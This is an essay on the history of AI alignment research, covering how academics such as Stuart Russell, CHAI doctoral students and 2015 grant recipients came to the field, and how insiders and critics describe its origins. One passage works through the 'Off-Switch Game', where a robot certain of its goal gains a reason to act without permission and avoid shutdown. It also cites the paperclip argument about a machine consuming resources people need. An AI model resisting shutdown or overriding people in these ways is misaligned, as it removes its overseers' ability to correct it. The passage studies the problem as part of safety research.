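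## First-hand accounts from university researchers

As far as anyone knows, none of the eight company researchers first learned of the alignment problem from a course, a supervisor or a paper. University researchers would be more likely to have learned of it that way, because professors choose their own subjects and pass them on to students. This section starts with Stuart Russell because he was already one of the best-known AI researchers when he took up the problem.

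### Stuart Russell's account

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book about controlling advanced AI, Russell traces his interest to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, which he read in the 1980s, soon after moving to Berkeley. In the novel, a young critic asks a panel of leading literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The question confuses the panellists, who have been thinking about beating each other. It occurred to Russell that AI researchers had given just as little thought to what would happen if they succeeded.

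Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" It discussed possible good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion. In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture". According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he left thinking that most people in the field were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances in AI.

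Russell writes that by 2013 he had become convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he first presented the idea in public, to an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including everyone dying and everyone living forever, and chose the invention of superintelligent AI. Then he asked the audience to imagine that aliens had announced that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years.

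By this account, Russell had been asking the question for more than a decade when the Singularity Institute opened in 2000. But he had left it unanswered for most of his career, and it is less clear what changed his mind. In February 2014, he told GiveWell that the case for waiting was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because progress had sped up in many parts of AI and companies could gain billions of dollars from small improvements.

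Other people's arguments may have helped persuade Russell. He told GiveWell that Bostrom's "paperclip argument" applied whether people wrote down a machine's goal or taught it through rewards. In that argument, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including things people need to live. Russell also suggested that GiveWell talk to Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer, too late to have persuaded Russell, but Bostrom had been publishing on the subject for years.

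GiveWell's notes don't mention MIRI, but Russell probably knew of its work. The 2010 edition of his textbook discusses Yudkowsky's proposals for a "Friendly AI", although Norvig may have written that passage. By 2014 Russell was also on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype, co-founded the centre and gave money to MIRI. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that many people had started to worry by 2010, but describes them as "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers".

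Russell's first exposure came through the academic pathway, if a campus novel counts as part of it. The deciding influence on him could have been progress in AI, the outsiders' arguments, or both.

### Turning the worry into research

When he spoke to GiveWell, Russell thought the main obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework to work in. He proposed sending about a dozen of them on a retreat for a week or two, and expected them to need a few more years to publish anything useful.

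He dates his own starting point to the same year. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, describes him riding the Paris Metro to choir practice one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, which he was about to rehearse. It struck him that AI should support moments like this one, though nobody could specify them as an objective for a machine. De Quetteville's *Will AI rule the world* tells the same story and adds that Russell came to think the whole field had made a dangerous mistake by building machines that pursue a fixed objective. By the spring of 2015, he was discussing AI "provably aligned" with human values, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*.

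The Metro story is neat, and Russell was telling it years afterwards. The idea also built on his paper with Andrew Ng about inferring a person's goals from behaviour, published in 2000, long before he considered the risk urgent. After 2013 he added the idea that a machine should remain unsure what people want, because the uncertainty gives it a reason to let them correct it.

"The Off-Switch Game", which Russell wrote with his student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the Berkeley professors Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, works this out in a simple case. A robot is considering an action worth an unknown amount *u* to a person. It has three options:

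- It can act, which is worth the average of *u* over everything the robot thinks possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A person who knows what they want will allow it if *u* is positive and switch the robot off otherwise, so this is worth the average of *u* with every negative value replaced by 0.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, but waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by letting the person decide whether to switch it off. Waiting is never worse than the other two options as long as the person makes no mistakes. If the robot were certain that *u* was 10, waiting would gain it nothing, and even a small delay would give it a reason to act without permission.

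This paper used tools from ordinary computer science and economics, but Bostrom and MIRI had done the most to draw attention to the problem of a machine that resists being switched off. When the Future of Life Institute interviewed Hadfield-Menell for its alignment podcast in 2018, the topics included inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell and Ng had worked on, and corrigibility, a term introduced by researchers at MIRI and FHI. Russell's group had combined two lines of work with different origins, so we can't tell from its papers which pathway its members took.

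### Doctoral students at CHAI

Hadfield-Menell is the most likely example of a student who entered the field through a supervisor. Filan (2021) introduced him on the AI safety podcast AXRP as a graduating doctoral student advised by Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. He wrote his early alignment papers with all three, starting from the question Russell had just taken up. He now runs his own alignment group at MIT, where he can introduce students to the problem. Still, his list of advisers doesn't show whether he had read about alignment before he met them.

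Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, was a doctoral student in the same group. He said that many long conversations with Hadfield-Menell in the first couple of years of his doctorate helped shape his view of research on existential risk from AI. Filan was already in the field before those conversations, having co-written a 2016 paper with Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, about whether an intelligent agent would change its own goals.

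Rohin Shah probably joined the effective altruism community before he began working on alignment. According to Machine Ethics' *Pages tagged*, the index of a podcast he appeared on, he began his doctorate in program synthesis, getting computers to write programs from descriptions of what they should do. He became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was really important and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year. In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Shah writes that he used to run effective altruism groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington. He went to DeepMind after finishing his doctorate at CHAI, so he presumably led the Washington group before he joined CHAI.

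Effective altruists may well have persuaded Shah to change subject, but the podcast's summary doesn't name anyone, and people who run student groups hear many arguments that don't change their own research. CHAI's contribution is clearer. It let him make the change without leaving academia or starting his degree again.

Adam Gleave led the 80,000 Hours student group at Cambridge before he came to Berkeley for a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Alex Turner and Scott Emmons, who were among the eleven researchers interviewed in 2022, had also come across Bostrom or effective altruism before they worked at CHAI, whereas Vael Gates met the community through CHAI.

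Of the four doctoral students described here, Gleave and probably Shah came from effective altruism, Filan had worked on safety elsewhere, and only Hadfield-Menell seems to have been brought in by his supervisor. These four students' histories are the easiest to find, so the sample favours people who host podcasts and write on forums. A student who came to CHAI because Russell taught a good course would have had less reason to write publicly about it.

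### Researchers at other universities

Some academics worked on versions of the alignment problem before there was a community to join. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington published "The First Law of Robotics", about how to stop a planning program from doing harm while pursuing its goal. In their example, someone tells a software agent to free up disk space and it deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated much the same failure with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase.

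Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. In 2012 he presented a paper on how to keep AI from behaving in ways its designers did not intend. It won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that people had by then largely forgotten the paper. He found the ideas in Russell's book very similar to those in his paper and took this as a kind of vindication.

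Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville has said in interviews that he came to the subject through computer security. He had been working on ways to detect programs that play online poker, and began to wonder what would happen as such programs became more capable. He was soon in touch with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and Kaj Sotala, a regular writer on LessWrong, wrote a long survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, which MIRI published in 2013.

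Hibbard and Yampolskiy both had technical careers, and at least the beginnings of their own questions, before they had much to do with the institute, so they do not belong to the community pathway despite this contact. But the contact means a survey in 2015 could easily have counted them as community members.

Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a theory of intelligence with no particular connection to safety. Shane Legg and Jan Leike both chose to study under him when they were already interested in human-level AI. Another of his students, Tom Everitt, wrote a thesis on making such AI safe, and in 2018 he and Hutter co-wrote a review of the safety literature. Hutter's students may have drawn him towards the subject at least as much as he drew them. Counting supervisors as a route into the field would miss this, because it assumes that professors influence their students and not the reverse.

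### The grants of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. According to the institute, Russell gave one of the opening talks, and the founders of DeepMind attended or signed the resulting open letter. The letter called for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk then promised $10 million to fund some of that research.

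The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) records that about 300 researchers and groups asked for $105 million in grants, and 37 projects won about $7 million. Elon Musk provided most of the money awarded, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Established academics could apply without joining an organization, so the grants are a natural test of whether they would take up alignment research and stay with it.

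The report lists every recipient. Sorting them by their affiliations and known histories before 2015 gives this rough breakdown:

| Recipients | Grants | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| People with ties to MIRI, FHI, CFAR, LessWrong or effective altruism | 10 | $2.45 million |
| Stuart Russell | 1 | $0.34 million |
| Other computer science faculty, no obvious earlier ties | 16 | $2.73 million |
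| Everyone else, including ethicists, an economist and junior scientists | 10 | $1.18 million |

Bostrom's $1.5 million for a research centre accounts for most of the first row. Open Philanthropy also counted ten grants to the community in a later review: eight to people or organisations in effective altruism, and one each to CFAR and its summer camp SPARC. It did not name the eight, so the two lists may differ by a person or two. Seth Baum, who studied global catastrophic risks and is in the last row, could reasonably go in the first.

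The sixteen faculty members included Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society; Manuela Veloso, a past president; and Francesca Rossi, who led the organisation behind another of the big AI conferences. Etopia News (2015) quotes Dietterich saying that many of the recipients were AAAI members. Faculty members with "no obvious ties" could still have indirect ones, though. Percy Liang of Stanford, for example, supervised Jacob Steinhardt, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2013.

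### What the recipients did next

Open Philanthropy reported that after a year and a half, the 37 projects had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and recipients had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were describing their existing work as safety research. The number of papers can't rule that out, since someone who relabels a project will publish just as many.

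Publications from 2018 and 2019 give a partial answer to who kept going. At least five of the sixteen were still working on related questions:

- Dietterich wrote two 2019 papers with Dan Hendrycks, on image classifiers that meet distorted pictures and on detecting unfamiliar inputs.
- Liang worked on defences against adversarial examples.
- Stefano Ermon worked on inferring the goals of several agents at once.
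- Rossi co-wrote a paper on building ethical limits into AI.
- Vincent Conitzer helped design a system for matching kidney donors that uses the public's moral judgments to break ties.

All five would count under a broad definition of AI safety, but a definition limited to people who work mainly on aligning advanced AI would probably include only Russell among the seventeen professors. In 2018, the Future of Life Institute awarded a second round of grants, this time for work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Only two people from the first list, Ermon and Owain Evans of FHI, led projects again.

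A professor who never makes alignment their main subject can still bring someone into the field. Rachel Freedman, first author of Conitzer's kidney paper, worked on it as an undergraduate at Duke and later started a doctorate at CHAI.

Some junior recipients also went further in alignment research than their professors. Long Ouyang's project was about programs that write other programs from examples. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reports his complaint that such programs are truthful but not helpful, since a user who asks for a word starting with "a" may get just "a". He planned to use research on how people infer each other's intentions from their words. In 2022 he was the first author of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which describes one of the most widely used methods to come out of alignment research.

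### Did the community create the academic pathway?

A sceptic can make a strong case that the academic pathway was a branch of the community pathway whose members drew university salaries. Tallinn alone paid for the Puerto Rico conference. Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI, helped run the grant competition and later joined Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, who had debated strategy with MIRI in 2013, sat on the review panel and pushed for eleven proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that without him they would not have passed the first round. Open Philanthropy also gave about $5.5 million to start CHAI in 2016.

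The community also had a motive for recruiting professors. *Book Review* (2020), published on the leading rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, valued Russell's book partly as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously.

But several recipients had been working on their questions long before the grants. Weld's 2015 project was about planners that cannot tell good side effects from bad ones, a problem he had written about in 1994. Russell had been working on learning preferences from behaviour since at least 2000, and three of the 37 projects dealt with that subject. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Dietterich presented his grant as the next step in the history of AI, an argument that does not depend on any view about superintelligence. He said researchers had begun with problems where they knew everything about the world, moved on in the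 1980s to uncertainties they could list, and now had to deal with the "unknown unknowns" that designers had not anticipated.

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at a Swiss AI laboratory, rejected the community's approach. He argued in his proposal that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines, which MIRI was pursuing, rest on unrealistic assumptions and run into paradoxes. He wanted to let such machines gain experience gradually and test how they behaved under pressure.

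The influence of money is also harder to trace than the sceptic suggests. Musk said he donated because leading AI researchers were calling safety important, so the academics' signatures helped to produce the grants as well as the other way round. The grants were small and gave a professor with a large laboratory little reason to abandon a successful subject. Many ran for three years and averaged about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

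The strongest evidence for the sceptic is that academics who had the questions but no money or organised support drew few others into the work. Weld and Etzioni subtitled their 1994 paper "a call to arms", but hardly anyone responded. Russell's workshop a few years later attracted little interest in the long term, and Hibbard's prize-winning paper was largely forgotten. Once Russell had a funded centre, students such as Shah could move into alignment and finish a doctorate in it. The professors thought of their questions without the community's help, but they recruited very few people until it helped to pay for the jobs.

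The dependence was already starting to weaken. In February 2014 Russell thought the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, was unlikely to pay for such research until the research had a technical framework. Within about three years, a programme director there had contacted him, partly because of the Puerto Rico letter, and Russell was pressing for one of the foundation's calls for proposals to include language like that of the 2015 competition.

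## Histories of the field by insiders and outside scholars

First-hand accounts each cover one career, but some people who help run the field and some who study it from outside have tried to describe it as a whole. Most of them trace it to the community around LessWrong and effective altruism, whether they admire that community or think it dangerous. Few set out to learn how individual researchers entered the field, and much of their evidence is about who funded whom, who read whom and who worked together in the 2020s.

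### Habryka's account from LessWrong

Oliver Habryka has run LessWrong since 2017. In late 2024 he published Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for about $3 million to keep the site and its conference venue in Berkeley running for another year. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, so he had a strong reason to persuade readers that LessWrong mattered.

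Habryka wrote that in 2017 people basically could not understand or contribute to alignment research from public texts alone, or needed more than 200 hours to do so. They depended on conversations with a few core researchers, mostly around MIRI and Paul Christiano. He credited the Alignment Forum with changing this, and said that by 2020 many people could get started after 20 to 30 hours of reading.

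If he is right, most people who entered before 2018 had to know someone in a small circle, and the community pathway was almost the only one. His evidence is mainly testimonials. Evan Hubinger said he first understood Christiano's research programme as a whole when he read a 2018 explanation of it by Alex Zhu, and that this was a major reason he later worked on it. Rohin Shah said a 2018 cartoon series by two MIRI researchers gave him some understanding of MIRI's theoretical work. Shah also thought the forum had raised the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

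The testimonials are good evidence that outsiders struggled to follow MIRI's and Christiano's work, but weaker evidence about the rest of the field. Shah did his doctorate at CHAI, and his comment implies that someone could become an alignment researcher there without understanding MIRI's main programme. Newcomers could also read *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", or study the courses on MIRI's list as Nate Soares had, though he still went to a workshop before MIRI hired him. Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work, which is unlikely to deter someone willing to spend five years on a doctorate.

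Habryka also claimed that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers, which he listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI. He gave his evidence in a footnote:

- **DeepMind:** Shane Legg posted on LessWrong early on and credited Yudkowsky for his decision to work on AGI. Demis Hassabis often referred to LessWrong ideas and spoke at FHI and at the Singularity Summit, a conference the Singularity Institute started.
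- **OpenAI:** LessWrong ideas influenced the founding team, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, was at a CFAR workshop with Habryka in 2015.
- **xAI:** Musk had clearly read a lot of LessWrong, and *Superintelligence*, which drew on its ideas, influenced him strongly.
- **Anthropic:** Many of its leaders read LessWrong or write on it.

Legg began his doctorate six years before LessWrong opened and told TIME that Kurzweil's book had prompted it, so the site cannot have started him on AI, though Yudkowsky's earlier writing might have helped. The influence of *Superintelligence* on Musk could equally be evidence of Oxford's influence. Sutskever's attendance at the workshop shows that he had met the community by 2015, but he may have gone because he was already interested. Even if Habryka is right about all four companies, their leaders mostly affected how many safety jobs there were, which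 doesn't explain how the people who took those jobs had become interested.

Habryka also told donors that the harm done by his wider social circle was probably about as large as the good, and that he was unsure which was larger. Lightcone Infrastructure repeated the claims about 2017 and the four companies in the next year's appeal. Habryka largely stood by them, but acknowledged that not everyone who starts thinking about AI comes through LessWrong.

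### Ahmed's "epistemic community"

The best-known study by outsiders is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They describe an "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their view, it sustains itself through online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. Its members then take its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

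Ahmed and her colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and goes to work on language models at a technology company. They say real people take a similar path. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler both followed something like it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of practice for the field, describes the study by Ahmed and her team as an ethnography based on forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said the study began because she wanted to know how the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's money would affect an already close-knit community. In 2022 he was giving large sums to causes favoured by effective altruists. On the philosophy podcast Overthink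 (*Episode 101*), she said the team began by looking at his FTX Future Fund to see who did safety work. Many of the people doing this work had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied physics or philosophy. They tended to have read the same books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

A list that starts with an effective altruist's grants will contain many people with ties to effective altruism, much as Open Philanthropy's surveys did. The dates are also late for a study of early researchers, since Ord's book came out in 2020 and the fund was making grants in 2022. For the 2010s, Ahmed relies mostly on her own memories of graduate school at Berkeley. She noticed people with these interests at AI events there and thought they were tightly clustered and outside the mainstream.

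Ahmed's team asked how the community develops and maintains itself, a narrower question than where its members came from. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, describing the community as having developed mainly outside universities. It also draws on the work of Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the field's ideas to a bundle of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, and through them to eugenics. Torres told Hendrix that AI safety "emerged directly out of" the movement built on these ideologies.

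Torres belonged to that movement for ten years and worked on AI safety, so this is partly a former insider's account. But the examples Torres gave Hendrix were company founders, beginning with Legg and Hassabis. Habryka and Torres therefore tell much the same story about DeepMind, Habryka to raise money for the community and Torres to warn people about it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both have a stronger case if the community had a large influence.

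### Taillandier's interviews

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) uses material from closer to the period. It combines three separate projects, on tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. The AI part draws on documents and on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, conducted between 2016 and 2021 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. The team added 15 interviews on AI safety for the joint paper.

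They conclude that effective altruists rely on claims to technical expertise when deciding what to fund, and sometimes try to change who counts as an expert. Doctors already had effective treatments for tropical diseases, and effective altruists paid to distribute them. For AI safety, effective altruists thought the relevant expertise did not yet exist and that they had to help create it.

Holden Karnofsky's change of mind is the main example. In 2011 he would not recommend a grant to MIRI, partly because few people who seemed better placed to judge its work had endorsed it. After *Superintelligence* and the 2015 open letter, he decided that no academic field had the expertise he had been looking for, and he knew of no one who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy reversed its position on MIRI and on AI safety that year, and later funded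 university research. This supports the view that the community helped build the academic pathway, though only from 2015.

Two of the interviews are more directly about entry. A graduate student in computer science had rejected effective altruists' arguments about AI because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. A moral argument changed his mind after he thought about population ethics, the part of philosophy that deals with the value of future people's lives. A computer science professor told the interviewers that he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and be unable to support as many students. A survey of alignment researchers would not have included him or anyone else who stayed out for the same reason.

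### Insularity and where researchers publish

In late 2025 Transformer, an online magazine about AI, published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The essay traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky and presents Bostrom and Russell as academics who later brought the subject to mainstream machine learning researchers. That chronology leaves out Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper and Russell's 1995 textbook. The essay also says that many of the most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter novel, with shaping their decision to join the field, but it gives no count. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 11 percent of respondents named his writing among their four main influences.

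Most of the essay is about the close ties among people in the field, who share funders, live in a few cities, and are often friends or partners. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

The essay's best evidence about earlier years comes from academics. David Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, said that most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. That reputation would have discouraged academics from entering the field on their own. It would also have given those who did related work a reason to call it something else, which would make them harder to find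 now.

The reputation may also have affected where people published. According to Transformer, authors join the Alignment Forum by earning the trust of existing members, for example with good posts on LessWrong, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough. In 2023 Krueger said researchers outside universities had told him they avoided machine learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write papers for those venues, or were too busy. Someone's choice of venue can therefore reflect admission rules and habits as well as how they entered the field.

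This affects how to read the study by Kirchner and colleagues, who found theoretical work mostly on the forum and applied work mostly in preprints. They had started from a 2020 bibliography and added only papers they were confident about. Their data at first showed preprints declining in recent years, which they found suspicious. They trained a program to tell alignment papers from other papers that alignment researchers cite, and ran it on a large collection of AI preprints. With the extra papers included, the number of preprints was also growing fast, and the division between theoretical and applied work was still real but smaller than the incomplete original list had suggested.

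Researchers have always had other outlets besides the forum. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the forum their main platform for sharing research.

Roytburg and Miller instead studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the boundary was less sharp than it appears from co-authorship alone.

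Another 1,233 of those authors had published only on safety, about twice McAleese's 2025 estimate of full-time technical researchers. Many were probably machine learning researchers who would not describe themselves as part of the community. Roytburg and Miller still write that AI safety began with philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They base that history on earlier texts, and it cannot be tested with a co-authorship network that starts in 2020.

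### Replies to the critics

One reply is that the critics have described several groups as one. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers use the word "alignment" for conflicting aims, cites evidence that they also cluster socially, and recommends separate pools of reviewers. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about a good deal too, but some partly agreed with Transformer, listing insularity and the promotion of fringe views among the community's mistakes.

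Insiders also dispute the idea that the community grew up outside universities. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, the founders of effective altruism and rationalism were largely academics and technology workers. But one of Taillandier's interviewees said that none of the main advocates for effective altruist causes had a professional background in them. Both can be right, since a philosopher at Oxford is an academic but may have no training in computer science.

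Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had earlier found some of the papers published alongside Ahmed's too negative or too ready to generalise about people. He and his co-editor saw this as pressure to avoid criticising those in power, and the authors reviewed one another's work instead. This arrangement may have been fair to papers about power, but sympathetic reviewers would have been less likely to ask whether people who shared a funder had also entered the field in the same way.

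### From overlap to origin

Suppose there are two researchers, Bea and Carl, both invented. Bea read LessWrong in 2011, gave up physics and retrained in machine learning to work on alignment. Carl had been studying how robots infer people's goals since 2008, with ordinary university funding. In 2017 he took a grant from Open Philanthropy because it was available, and began to describe his work in the funder's terms. By 2020 both have the same funder, speak at the same workshops and use the same vocabulary. Anyone studying the field in 2020 would see two people with the same ties, even though the community recruited Bea into alignment and absorbed Carl when his research was already under way.

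Dates can rule out some explanations, because nothing can have recruited a person who was already doing the work when it began. Many of the things that the critics point to as links between researchers are fairly recent:

| Shared institution, text or funder | Began |
|---|---|
| LessWrong | 2009 |
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 |
| Future of Life Institute grants | 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety | 2015 to 2016 |
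| Alignment Forum | 2018 |
| *The Precipice* | 2020 |
| FTX Future Fund grants | 2022 |

The straight-line estimate implies that about half of the technical staff of 2019 were already in the field in 2017, so those people could not have entered through anything in the last three rows. LessWrong is old enough to have recruited almost anyone, but its age doesn't show that it did.

It also helps to know whether someone changed subject. Taillandier's graduate student reconsidered his career after he accepted a moral argument, as Bea did. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors whom the FTX Future Fund paid to do research instead of teaching for a term. They treated the money as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. They resemble Carl and are the clearest case of absorption in any of these works, although the case dates from 2022. For the 2010s, the best examples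 are Weld and Russell, who had published on related questions long before the community could fund them.

Shared venues could also be taken as evidence that the field came out of machine learning. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that AI safety had no conference of its own, and that its workshops had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the main AI conferences. The same paper says that the field had "attracted interest" from organisations concerned with existential risk, which suggests that the researchers were there first. Torres puts the movement first, and neither account says when individual researchers entered the field.

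*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) avoids the problem by separating the history of the field's questions from the history of its people. It traces alignment to problems that researchers set out in the mid-twentieth century in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state. It says the field's current members come largely from one community that wants to reduce existential risk.

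A historian could test this with the collection of forum posts and preprints that Kirchner's team released, which includes dates. For each author, the historian could check whether the first technical paper on a related problem came before the first forum post, and whether the subject of the papers changed after that post. This would still miss people who read LessWrong for years before posting, so the historian would have to ask them as well.
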